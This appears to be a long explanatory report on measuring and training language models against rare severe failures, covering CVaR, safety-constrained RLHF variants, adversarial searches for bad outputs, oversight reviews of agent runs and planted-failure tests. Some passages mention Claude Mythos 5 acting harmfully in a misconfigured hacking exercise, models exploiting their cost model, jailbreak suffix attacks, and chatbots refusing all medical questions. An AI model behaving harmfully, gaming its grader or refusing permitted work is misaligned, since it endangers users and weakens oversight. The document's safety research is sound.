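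*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls a decision-maker time-consistent if it later makes the choices it earlier assumed it would make. A decision-maker that optimizes the mean is time-consistent, but one that applies CVaR afresh at each step is not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) measures the effect on the seller of a stock option, who trades shares to limit possible losses. A plan made at the start with CVaR understated the capital the seller would need by 6%, because part of the plan was no longer optimal by the time it was due to be carried out.

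Gagne and Dayan describe two ways to restore consistency. One is a precommitted agent, which keeps judging everything from the starting point by adjusting the share of worst outcomes it averages over. After the payment system fails, the whole remaining episode lies inside the original tail, so the agent's share rises to 100% and it retries, as planned. If there is no trouble, its share falls to about 5.3% and it becomes more cautious. In a simulated walk past a lava pit, a precommitted agent took a riskier route at first and kept further from the pit later.

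A nested agent applies CVaR at the last step, uses the result in the step before, and works back to the start. It would cancel the order, as it had planned from the beginning. But its pessimism compounds across steps. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each stage yields 1 with a probability of 90% and −1 with a probability of 10%. Over four stages, ordinary CVaR at 10% is about 0.88. Nested CVaR at the same level is −4, a total that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

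Both remedies have problems. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that nested measures are more conservative and harder to interpret, while the best precommitted plan depends on past events as well as the current state. Training one rule for every level of caution can also be impossible. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a task in which the best plans for starting shares of 25%, 50% and 75% require three different actions in the same state at the same adjusted share. A chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt avoids these problems because it makes no later decisions.

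### When the mean is the right objective

Tail objectives take a lot of resources, but an evaluator can do without them when the stakes are low. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Those periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

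Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The system makes T decisions, a single decision can change the total benefit by at most ρ, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a mistake. The goal is a total benefit that falls short of a well-aligned system's by no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T

Since the total shortfall grows with √T, the average per decision shrinks as T increases. A hundred times as many decisions would reduce it to a tenth. The guarantee is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for simpler learning problems, but Christiano argues only that something similar is plausible for neural networks.

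A system that drafts birthday messages is low-stakes, because its worst message causes some embarrassment and its developer can correct the fault in the next version. A capped scale does no harm here either, because no message is far worse than the others. System B is high-stakes, because a patient's death is a large loss that retraining cannot reverse. At a million answers a day and a week between updates, B would give about 7,000 fatal recommendations before its developer could correct it.

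The stakes depend partly on how people use a system. If a pharmacist checked every dose before it reached a patient, most of B's fatal answers would only waste the time needed to reject them. The hospital could then reasonably compare averages, provided that the pharmacist kept catching errors that appear once in 1,000 answers, which the experiments on rare targets give reason to doubt.

AI systems can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand the steps, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that people recognise.

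Christiano introduced the distinction between low and high stakes to split a research problem into two parts, low-stakes decisions and the handling of catastrophes. Evaluators can use it to tell when the measured average is good enough. In high-stakes settings, the average is good enough only if the scale is uncapped and the failure rate is known.

### Objections to worst-case rules

Language models give almost any sequence of words a nonzero probability, so the worst possible answer from nearly every model is terrible. Under a strict worst-case rule, Systems A and B would tie if A had even a one in a trillion chance of recommending a fatal dose, and a chatbot that refused every medical question would beat both.

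Refusing can cause harm, as the NOHARM study of medical cases found. If the scale counted dangerous omissions, the silent chatbot would have a terrible worst case too. That would remove the reward for refusing, but the strict rule would then rate all three systems the same.

CVaR can also be too cautious, though less so. Liu and colleagues recommend a small share for uses such as medical and legal advice, and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where excessive caution makes answers less helpful or less varied. Suppose the hospital could also buy a third chatbot, whose bland answers always score 6.5. By CVaR at 1%, this chatbot narrowly beats B. Choosing it over B would give up about 700 points of helpfulness per 1,000 answers to avoid one fatal recommendation. That trade is worthwhile if a fatal answer deserves a score of −1,000, but not if it deserves −500. The hospital's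 choice of share therefore implies a penalty for fatal answers, even if the hospital hasn't worked out what that penalty is.

Strict worst-case rules also ignore probability. They treat a failure that happens once in 1,000 outputs like one that happens once in 10 billion, so the decision depends on the worst disaster anyone can imagine, however improbable. CVaR avoids this problem on a capped scale, where a one-in-10-billion failure barely changes CVaR at 1%. On an uncapped scale, the problem returns and also affects the mean. If that failure scored −1 trillion, it would lower the mean by 100 points and CVaR at 1% by 10,000. Nobody can verify such a low rate, so a choice between two systems would rest on a guess about each system's failure rate.

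A more practical rule is to judge the system by its highest failure rate in any situation on a stated list, instead of by the worst that could happen anywhere. This rule would have exposed Claude Mythos 5's harmful behaviour in the misconfigured hacking exercise if that exercise had been on the list.

This rule needs more data than it might seem to, because the highest of many noisy failure rates is usually an overestimate. If a system fails 1% of the time in each of 100 situations and the evaluator tests each one ten times, at least one situation will almost certainly show a failure rate of 10% or more. Retesting the worst-looking situations with fresh runs corrects most of this error.

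## Does training against the worst outcomes make models safer?

Researchers have tried several changes to RLHF that put more weight on harmful answers. In their experiments, harmful answers became less common, often with little or no measured loss of helpfulness. But most of those harmful answers occurred far more often than System B's one in 1,000, and there is much less evidence about failures that rare.

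### Limiting the average harm

Much of this work starts from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, and developers fit a reward model to the judgements of helpfulness and a cost model to the judgements of harm. Raters also mark each answer as safe or unsafe, which gives the cost scale a meaningful zero. Unsafe answers should cost more than 0 and safe ones less. Training then seeks the highest average reward that satisfies

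E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

where C(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x. This is an expected-cost constraint, because only the average cost has to stay below the limit. The algorithm enforces it by maximising reward − λ × cost, where λ is a penalty that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. The pressure to reduce harm therefore eases as soon as the average looks safe.

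*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the flaw in this rule "safety compensation", because very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. In its example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets the constraint, even though the second answer is unsafe.

System B could also meet the constraint. If each ordinary answer has a cost of −1, the average cost exceeds zero only if a fatal answer has a cost above 999. A cost model trained on comparisons is unlikely to assign such a high cost, for the same reason that reward models record so little about severity. If ordinary answers had a cost of −10 and fatal ones a cost of 20, a model could meet the constraint even if a third of its answers were fatal.

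Peng and colleagues tested the constraint on Alpaca-7B, an early open model. On one set of prompts, the model's average harm score was already below the limit before training, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the constraint improved the model only a little. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the researchers' own method.

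### Counting only the violations

Their method, rectified policy optimisation, replaces each cost with its positive part:

C⁺ = max(C, 0)

The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. Since C⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every answer is safe. Training subtracts λ times this average from the reward, and in this method λ can rise but never fall. The algorithm trains safe answers for helpfulness alone, and unsafe answers for helpfulness with a penalty for harm.

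The researchers compared this with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and on a newer small model, Llama 3.2-3B. They used the questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
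| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified penalty | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, rectified penalty | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both Safe RLHF models met the average constraint comfortably, but the cost model rated 9% and 23% of their answers unsafe. The rectified penalty more than halved those shares, and the reward model's helpfulness scores rose slightly. SACPO, a variant of DPO that was also compared, raised Llama's helpfulness by 2.90 but left 46% of its answers unsafe.

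The cost model that rated these answers had also guided the training, so the trained models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, also rated the rectified penalty's answers as safer than Safe RLHF's. Its ratings covered mostly different prompts, many of them openly malicious, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the cost model's. The evidence on helpfulness is weaker because GPT-4o was instructed to put harmlessness first when it compared pairs of answers for overall quality.

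The penalty still averages over violations, so a hundred answers with a cost of 5 each add as much to it as one answer with a cost of 500. A rare failure also adds little unless λ is large, and the researchers capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B. If System B's fatal answers each had a cost of 10, its penalty at that cap would be 0.001 × 10 × 15 = 0.15. B leads A by 0.193 on the hospital's scale, so it would stay ahead. Without a cap, λ would keep rising as long as fatal answers kept appearing in training, and the penalty would eventually put B behind A. But a batch of 128 answers has only a 12% chance of containing a fatal one.

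### Training on the worst answers

In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues trained language models with CVaR, an approach they called risk-averse RLHF. The model writes several answers, the algorithm ranks them by reward, and the model learns from the lowest-ranked ones. Developers choose what share of the answers the model learns from before training starts, so they have to train another model to get a different level of caution.

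In their September 2026 work on risk-conditioned fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues make the share of worst outcomes an input to the model, so users can change the level of caution without training another model. A small added network adjusts the model's parameters according to the chosen share, and another predicts the CVaR cut-off for each prompt.

The researchers trained with shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested on the shares in between, using 64 answers per prompt. The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.1-8B, on a safety task that covers 19 kinds of harm. Each score is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher means safer. The rows for risk-averse RLHF are from Liu and colleagues' own runs of that method.

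| Training of Llama 3.1-8B | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| None, but the prompt asks for caution | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Risk-averse RLHF on the worst 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Risk-averse RLHF on the worst 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.68 | 9.44 |

Training on the worst 10% made the bad answers much safer than training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training on the mean, and it did so without lowering the broader average. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the smallest model, Pythia-70M, scored 0.79 over the worst 80% of its reviews after training on the worst 10%, compared with 0.89 after training on the worst 90%. This may reflect a trade-off, but scores on this task varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

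The scores on the safety task measure only harm. A model could do well by giving short, empty answers, so the results can't show how much usefulness the model lost by becoming more cautious. The same cost model supplied both the training signal and the scores. As a check, Liu and colleagues had another model, Gemma 4, rate the safety of answers from Pythia-70M. It always preferred the risk-conditioned version to the untrained one, which supports the finding that training reduced harm. But it slightly preferred separate models that each specialised in one share to the risk-conditioned one.

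Averaging only the worst 20% of answers can still hide a rare failure, because that tail contains 13 of the 64 answers to each prompt. If a model failed severely once in 1,000 answers, about 6% of prompts would produce a severe failure, which would usually be averaged with 12 milder answers. If the ordinary answers in the tail scored 8.5 and a severe failure scored −20, the failures would lower the average CVaR by about 0.14. That is less than the typical variation of 0.17 between training runs, so the test could hardly distinguish this model from one that never failed severely.

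If users can adjust how cautious a model is, they can also make it less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting users to a tested range of settings and logging their choices. They leave open how a developer should decide what share of outcomes to count as the worst, but note that energy planning studies often use the worst 1% to 10%.

### Searching for the failures that remain

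Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to give that answer during training. As bad answers become rarer, the model gets fewer corrections. CVaR training has the same problem if it relies on the model's own answers. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find the failures. It learns to approximate a distribution in which the probability of each answer y is proportional to

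p(y) × e^(−β·r(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the main model gives the answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours low rewards. Suppose the main model gives a bad answer with a reward of −5 once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise an answer with a reward of 5. With β = 1, the bad answer makes up about 96% of the new distribution.

The second model only approximates this distribution, so the algorithm corrects its samples with importance weights. The algorithm then lowers the main model's probability of giving the bad answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the average reward up. The second model keeps learning throughout, so it can move on to whichever failures are still likely.

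The first test used DistilGPT2, a very small model, which had to continue the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens. A continuation counted as bad if it contained a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a bad one. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With the second model, it kept falling to a much lower level, and the average reward was almost the same. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward and the word list measured the result, so the model couldn't succeed just by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

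Larger experiments used a 135-million-parameter model that wrote up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed harmful and ordinary requests. The researchers' method also trains a second model, which roughly doubles the computation, so they gave every method the same number of samples. This left their main model with half as many updates. Even so, their method generally achieved a better balance between average performance and avoiding very bad outputs, especially where such outputs were least common.

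Reducing failures further did lower average performance. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable near the end of training if the objective penalizes drifting from the original model. The model with the best possible average still has some chance of giving a bad output, so any model with a lower chance must have a lower average.

They also calculated CVaR over much smaller tails than the other studies. For the smaller model, they used the worst five of 50,000 answers (0.01%) from each of ten training runs. For the larger one, they used the worst 30 of 10,000 answers (0.3%) from each of five runs. The conclusions were similar, though averaging five answers gives only a rough estimate for such a small tail.

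In these larger experiments, an output counted as bad if the reward model used in training scored it below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold by reading outputs, and most of those below it were egregiously bad. But a reward model that can't distinguish a correct dose from a fatal one might give a high score to a confident, well-written answer that recommends the fatal dose. The second model would then have no incentive to find that answer, and the evaluation wouldn't count it as bad.

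Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with a program that searches for ten tokens to add to a harmful request so that it succeeds. They drew 1,000 answers to each altered request and counted the attack as a success if even one was bad. Their method seemed to make the models more resistant, but they tested only ten requests.

It is unclear whether the method would work on leading models. A model that rarely fails at the start of training gives the second model little to learn from. The second model is also dangerous, since it learns to produce the outputs developers want to avoid and could do harm if someone stole it.

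### What a safety guarantee covers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a stricter constraint, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. Then they test the trained model on the prompts they set aside. With a cost limit of zero, it passes if

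mean cost + t × s / √m ≤ 0

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the chosen level of confidence. For 90% confidence and a large test, t is about 1.28. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one. At this level of confidence, the method should have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit.

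The guarantee covers the average cost, not individual answers. If System B's ordinary answers have a cost of −1 and its fatal ones have a cost of 100, its average cost is about −0.9. B would almost certainly pass a test of 4,000 answers, even though about four of them would be fatal.

The formula also assumes that the mean cost follows a bell curve, which can be a poor approximation when a few answers account for almost all the harm. If each fatal answer had a cost of 2,000, B's average cost would be about 1, which is above the limit. But a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no fatal answer, in which case B would pass. The chance of approving an unsafe system would therefore be 37% instead of the intended 10%.

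Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that doesn't assume a bell curve. It requires a known range of possible costs, and a wider range means it needs more test answers. If costs could run from −1 to 2,000, even a system whose answers all had a cost of −1 would need about 4.6 million test answers to pass.

Both tests assume that the cost model's scores are correct and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers acknowledge that harmful requests could become more common after release, or that users could reword them to avoid detection.

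In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, the method never returned a model with an average cost above the limit. By the rule of three, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 10%, so the trials are just enough to support the guarantee.

GPT-4 also judged answers to 100 new prompts from versions of Llama 3.2-3B trained with the new method and with Safe RLHF. It rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a lead that could be due to chance. This comparison is useful because an outside judge rated helpfulness separately from harm.

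Conformal tail-risk control statistically bounds the tail instead of the mean, without retraining the model. People score a sample of answers, and the method uses their scores to set the threshold of an automatic filter. It aims to keep a measure such as CVaR within a chosen limit, with high confidence. This targets the right quantity, but the sample still has to be large, because even after 500 answers without a severe failure, the failure rate could be 0.6%. Severe failures could then make up 60% of the worst 1% of answers.

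### When raters disagree about an answer

The methods that train on rewards and costs use a single score for each property of an answer, even if raters disagreed about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead. A wide range can reveal hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affected the raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater was or what instructions they followed.

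Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Clear instructions for committing a crime would do well with the first group and badly with the second, so they should have a wide range of scores. A developer can then judge each answer pessimistically, for example by a low quantile of its range. The researchers found that this greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

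This range covers different judgements of one answer, whereas CVaR covers different answers from one model. The range could still help with System B. If one pharmacist in five notices a fatal dose, a low quantile can reflect that pharmacist's judgement, while a majority vote would discard it. If all five miss the dose, the range will be narrow and won't reveal the error.

### How rare were the failures?

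The four training studies differ in how far into the tail they looked and in whether an outside judge checked the results.

| Training method | Largest model (parameters) | What the tests measured | Check from outside the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified penalty | 7 billion | Share of unsafe answers, still 4–9% after training | GPT-4o, mostly on other prompts |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | 8 billion | CVaR over the worst 20–80% | Gemma 4, on the smallest model |
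| Search for low-reward outputs | 1 billion | Share of bad outputs, and CVaR over the worst 0.01% and 0.3% | Word list, in the two-token experiment |
| High-confidence constraint | 3 billion | Average cost | GPT-4, on small sets of prompts |

In the first row, 4–9% of answers were still unsafe. That rate would be alarming in ordinary use, but many of the prompts asked for harmful content. These results are good evidence that training can make common failures less frequent. Only the search for low-reward outputs covered a tail smaller than one in 1,000, and it used the training reward model to identify bad outputs.

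Training against common failures might also reduce rare ones. Zhao and colleagues note that lowering the probability of one bad answer can also lower the probability of similar answers. This would help most if the rare failures resembled the common ones. But learning not to insult people or help with crimes does not teach a model to check the decimal point in a dose. Training also does not directly correct a failure that occurs only in a situation missing from the training prompts, such as the misconfigured hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 behaved harmfully.

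A direct test would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved a failure rate of one in 1,000, researchers would need about 47,000 answers from each version of the model, close to the 50,000 in Zhao and colleagues' larger sample. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, they would need about 4.7 million from each.

Importance sampling could reduce these numbers, and the second model that Zhao and colleagues train is the kind of substitute model it requires. But if developers used the same substitute to train a model and then to measure its failure rate, both steps would miss any failure that the substitute never produced. They would need a separately built search to check the result.

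## How could raters be asked about the worst cases, and their answers checked?

Training can reduce severe harm only if raters recognise the harm and can record how bad it is. Evaluators can help by changing what raters see and which questions they answer. For AI systems, researchers have tried asking raters to mark the errors in a machine translation before scoring it, and showing people the most critical moments in an agent's behaviour. Separate flags for severe failures, enriched samples for raters, and failure counts with an example attached remain proposals.

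### Asking for the worst output first

A rater who gives a batch one grade never has to say which output was the worst. An evaluator could ask for three answers in this order:

1. Which output could do the most harm?
2. What harm could it do, and how severe would that be?
3. How good is the batch as a whole?

If the grade is too high, the first answer shows whether the rater missed the danger or gave it too little weight.

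The closest test used single passages rather than batches. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had raters highlight every error in a translation, label each one minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The raters judged English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Their scores ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, more expensive expert evaluation, a higher share than when raters scored passages without marking errors. Raters took a median of 29 seconds per passage, compared with 38 for a method that also classifies each error by type.

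The researchers also tried replacing the raters' final scores with a formula that subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The formula ranked the systems less accurately, so the raters' scores contained information that the list of errors didn't. But each system's overall result was still an average over its passages, which would hide a rare major error.

### Flags, enriched samples and counts

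A separate flag keeps severe failures from being hidden in the average. The evaluator defines a severe failure, with examples, and the rater answers yes or no for each output. The report then gives the number of flags beside the average. For a batch of 100 answers from System B with one fatal recommendation, it would give an average of 7.128 and one severe failure. A single flag should send the output to an expert instead of to a vote, because the raters who missed the danger would outvote the one who saw it. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how many severe failures per 10,000 outputs are acceptable. Without such a limit, the flag becomes a strict worst-case rule that rejects every system.

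An enriched sample gives raters more failures, and people find targets more reliably when targets are more common. Suppose a filter marks 200 of 10,000 answers as suspicious. Raters read all 200, plus 200 drawn at random from the other 9,800. Weights then correct for the enrichment, as in the proposal for replayed conversations. Each suspicious answer counts once, and each randomly drawn answer counts 49 times because it represents 49 answers.

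For this to work, the raters must grade each answer separately. A rater who forms one overall impression of the 400 answers will think the system fails far more often than it does, and weighting can't correct that impression. The filter also needs checking. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) ranked an agent's decisions in an Atari game by how little room for error they left. The riskiest 5% contained 47% of the agent's losses, but someone who reviewed only those decisions would miss more than half of the losses.

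Once the failures have been found, it is better to tell decision-makers both how often they occur and what they look like, as in "3 in 10,000, like this one." "The system scored 7.19" leaves the failures out, and a single alarming example doesn't show how common they are. The report should add that, with only three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 in 10,000. If the three failures differ a lot, showing one picked at random and also the worst is fairer than letting the evaluator choose.

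### Showing an agent's critical moments

Reading a whole episode takes much longer than reading a chatbot's answer, and most of an agent's steps are routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people only the moments when the agent's choice matters most. Their method uses Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates of the total reward that will follow each possible action. The importance of a situation s is

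I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

The program ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important situations, each as a short clip with the moves before and after it. Forty people then watched clips of two agents and chose which one should play for them, with a bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with these clips as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips. Choosing more varied moments also helped when the two agents were close in skill.

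Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) studied a case closer to that of Systems A and B in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They trained two programs to steer a simulated car. The programs crashed at similar rates, about once in 700 time steps for the first and once in 640 for the second, but the second also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical moments from each program, moments chosen at random, or a minute of continuous driving. Then they said when they would take over the steering. Only those who had seen the critical moments took over significantly more often from the worse program. They also reported more trust in the better program, but that difference was not statistically significant.

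One weakness is that viewers can react to a mistake on the screen but may not notice when something is missing. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 72 people and the video game Pong, people trusted a program significantly less after seeing it make a wrong move at a critical moment. When the clips instead left out a type of moment that the program should have treated as critical, trust did not fall significantly.

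HIGHLIGHTS can leave out the moments an evaluator needs because it relies on the agent's own estimates. If an agent values deleting a customer's records at 5.0 and asking for permission at 4.9, the gap of 0.1 is too small for the deletion to appear among the clips. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important situations. They also warn that viewers may give a clip too much or too little weight unless they know how likely the situation is, which is a reason to attach a count to each clip.

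The method also had trouble separating competent agents. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compared three agents that could all play the game Frogger fairly well, although the best scored about twice as much as the others. Many of the 74 participants could not pick the better agent from HIGHLIGHTS clips. The paper's alternative method runs two agents together, finds situations where they choose different actions, and lets each continue for a few steps. It then shows the cases where the agents end up furthest apart in value. This significantly improved people's choices for all three pairs of agents. In a driving task where 45 people had to identify each agent's priorities, the two methods did about equally well.

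A hospital could use the same idea by sending identical questions to both chatbots and giving pharmacists the pairs of answers whose recommended doses differ most. This would expose most of B's fatal answers, but would miss those where both chatbots recommend the same fatal dose.

Agents built on language models usually have no Q-values, so evaluators need another way to find the critical steps. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a Claude model flagged suspicious passages in failed runs that averaged 73 messages each, and human annotators confirmed, corrected or rejected the model's choices. Reviewers for *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) looked for the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or false belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing its task. Both projects started from failed runs. But an agent can do severe harm while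 completing its task, so a safety reviewer would also have to read successful runs and look for the first step that did damage.

Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well these methods work. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults, so they were confident while missing defects that caused no visible error.

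### Putting severities on a scale with no floor

Raters who recognise a fatal answer still need a scale that can express how bad it is. A scale from 0 to 10 would again cap the severity they can report. Economists have an alternative, the standard gamble, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a risky one.

Suppose a pharmacist can have an answer worth 7.0 for certain, or a gamble that gives an answer worth 7.2 with probability 1 − p and a fatal answer with probability p. The evaluator changes p until the pharmacist finds the two equally good. If x is the score of the fatal answer, then

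7.0 = (1 − p) × 7.2 + p × x, so x = 7.2 − 0.2/p

A pharmacist who is indifferent when the chance of the fatal answer is one in 1,000 gives that answer a score of −193. Indifference at one in 5,000 implies a score of about −1,000, and at one in a million, about −200,000. The score has no lower limit, because that chance can always be smaller.

Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 5,000 and one in 50,000, so the evaluator can use a chain of gambles with larger probabilities. Suppose a useless answer is 7 points worse than an ordinary one. If the pharmacist is indifferent between a certain useless answer and a 1% chance of an answer that puts the patient in hospital, with an ordinary answer otherwise, the hospital stay is 700 points worse than an ordinary answer. If the pharmacist also judges a certain hospital stay to be as bad as a 1% chance of death, death is 70,000 points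 worse. But errors multiply along the chain, so being wrong by a factor of two at both links can make the result wrong by a factor of four.

Asking both ways is a useful check. If the same person rates a fatal answer at −1,000 directly and −70,000 through the chain, the evaluator does not yet know how severe that person thinks it is.

A pharmacist may refuse a gamble because they think death is extremely bad or because they dislike risk in general, and either reason lowers x. If the evaluator then puts these scores into CVaR, the dislike of risk counts twice.

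### Learning how much the tail should count

An evaluator can also ask people to choose between whole batches and work out how much weight they give to the worst outputs. The usual tool is the ordered weighted average (OWA), which attaches weights to positions in a ranking instead of to particular outputs. If z_1 is the worst of n scores and z_n the best, then

OWA = w_1 × z_1 + w_2 × z_2 + … + w_n × z_n

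where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Someone who cares more about bad outcomes than good ones has weights that never rise from worst to best. The table applies four sets of weights to a batch of five answers from System B, one of them fatal, on the capped scale.

| Rule | Weights, from worst to best | Score of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.76 |
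| Gradually falling weights | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 4.32 |
| CVaR at 40% | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each choice between batches rules out some weights. Suppose one batch scores 0, 10 and 10, and another scores 5, 6 and 7. A person who chooses the second must have weights for which

5w_1 + 6w_2 + 7w_3 ≥ 10w_2 + 10w_3, or 5w_1 ≥ 4w_2 + 3w_3

Equal weights fail this test, so the person is not using the mean. More choices narrow the possibilities further.

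In *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion*, Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) infer the weights from people's past decisions, without an interview. For each decision, their program finds the group of all weight sets that would make the chosen option the best available. It then looks for a single set of weights as close as possible to all of these groups, so it can handle people whose decisions are not perfectly consistent.

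Their worked example has four options, each with a cost in three scenarios. Sorted from highest to lowest, the costs are (21, 15, 14), (20, 16, 11), (19, 17, 13) and (18, 18, 13). The decision-maker picks the first option. If the weights can't increase from the highest cost to the lowest, only ½, ½ and 0 can explain this choice, which is CVaR over the worst two thirds. All four options then have a weighted cost of 18, so the first option is only tied for best. One decision can reveal a lot about how someone weighs costs, but it can also yield exact weights for someone who chose carelessly.

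The tests used simulated decision-makers whose true weights the researchers knew. Each made 16 choices, picking 20 of 40 items each time, with five scenarios. For those who weighted outcomes almost equally, the method recovered the weights very well, even compared with a method that used 320 comparisons between pairs of options. Those close to the worst-case rule, who care most about the tail, were the hardest to measure. For them, the method did no better than 16 paired comparisons, because many different weights lead to the same cautious choices. When the true weights were very near the worst-case rule, more than half of the program's estimates put all the weight on the worst outcome.

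Batches also have to be large enough to include the rare outputs being asked about. Choices between batches of five show how much a rater cares about the worst fifth of outputs, but not the worst thousandth. Nobody can compare batches of 1,000 by reading them, so the evaluator would have to describe them in counts, such as "990 good answers, nine clumsy ones and one fatal one".

Choices between batches can't separate severity from weight either. Someone who rejects a batch with a fatal answer may think a score of 0 is too high for that answer, or may want the worst position to count for more. For the hospital, the simplest solution is to set severities with gambles and then use the ordinary mean, which is enough to reject System B once the scale has no cap.

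### Planting known failures

An evaluator can't tell from the flags alone how many failures the raters missed, but can measure this by planting failures. A pharmacist alters correct answers to make them dangerous, for example by multiplying a dose by ten or deleting a warning. The evaluator mixes the altered answers in with the rest and counts how many the raters find.

The count can mislead unless the raters also judge the originals. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judge models on 300 runs of a customer-support agent with one planted fault each, and on 100 clean runs. A small judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs, which sounds excellent, but it also flagged every clean one. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference:

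discrimination = share of altered runs flagged − share of their originals flagged

A larger judge model received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of four kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required check. None of these faults changed the reply, so the judge flagged the original runs without the faults just as often. When the same model received every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and no clean runs.

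The judge still did badly on promises that the researcher had added to the reply. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. If the test had used only the sentence it always flagged, the judge would have looked perfect, so an evaluator should plant each kind of failure in several wordings.

The planted failures also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Litvak's first set of errors in psychology papers was so easy that AI reviewers soon found nearly all of them, and making harder ones required deleting text. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

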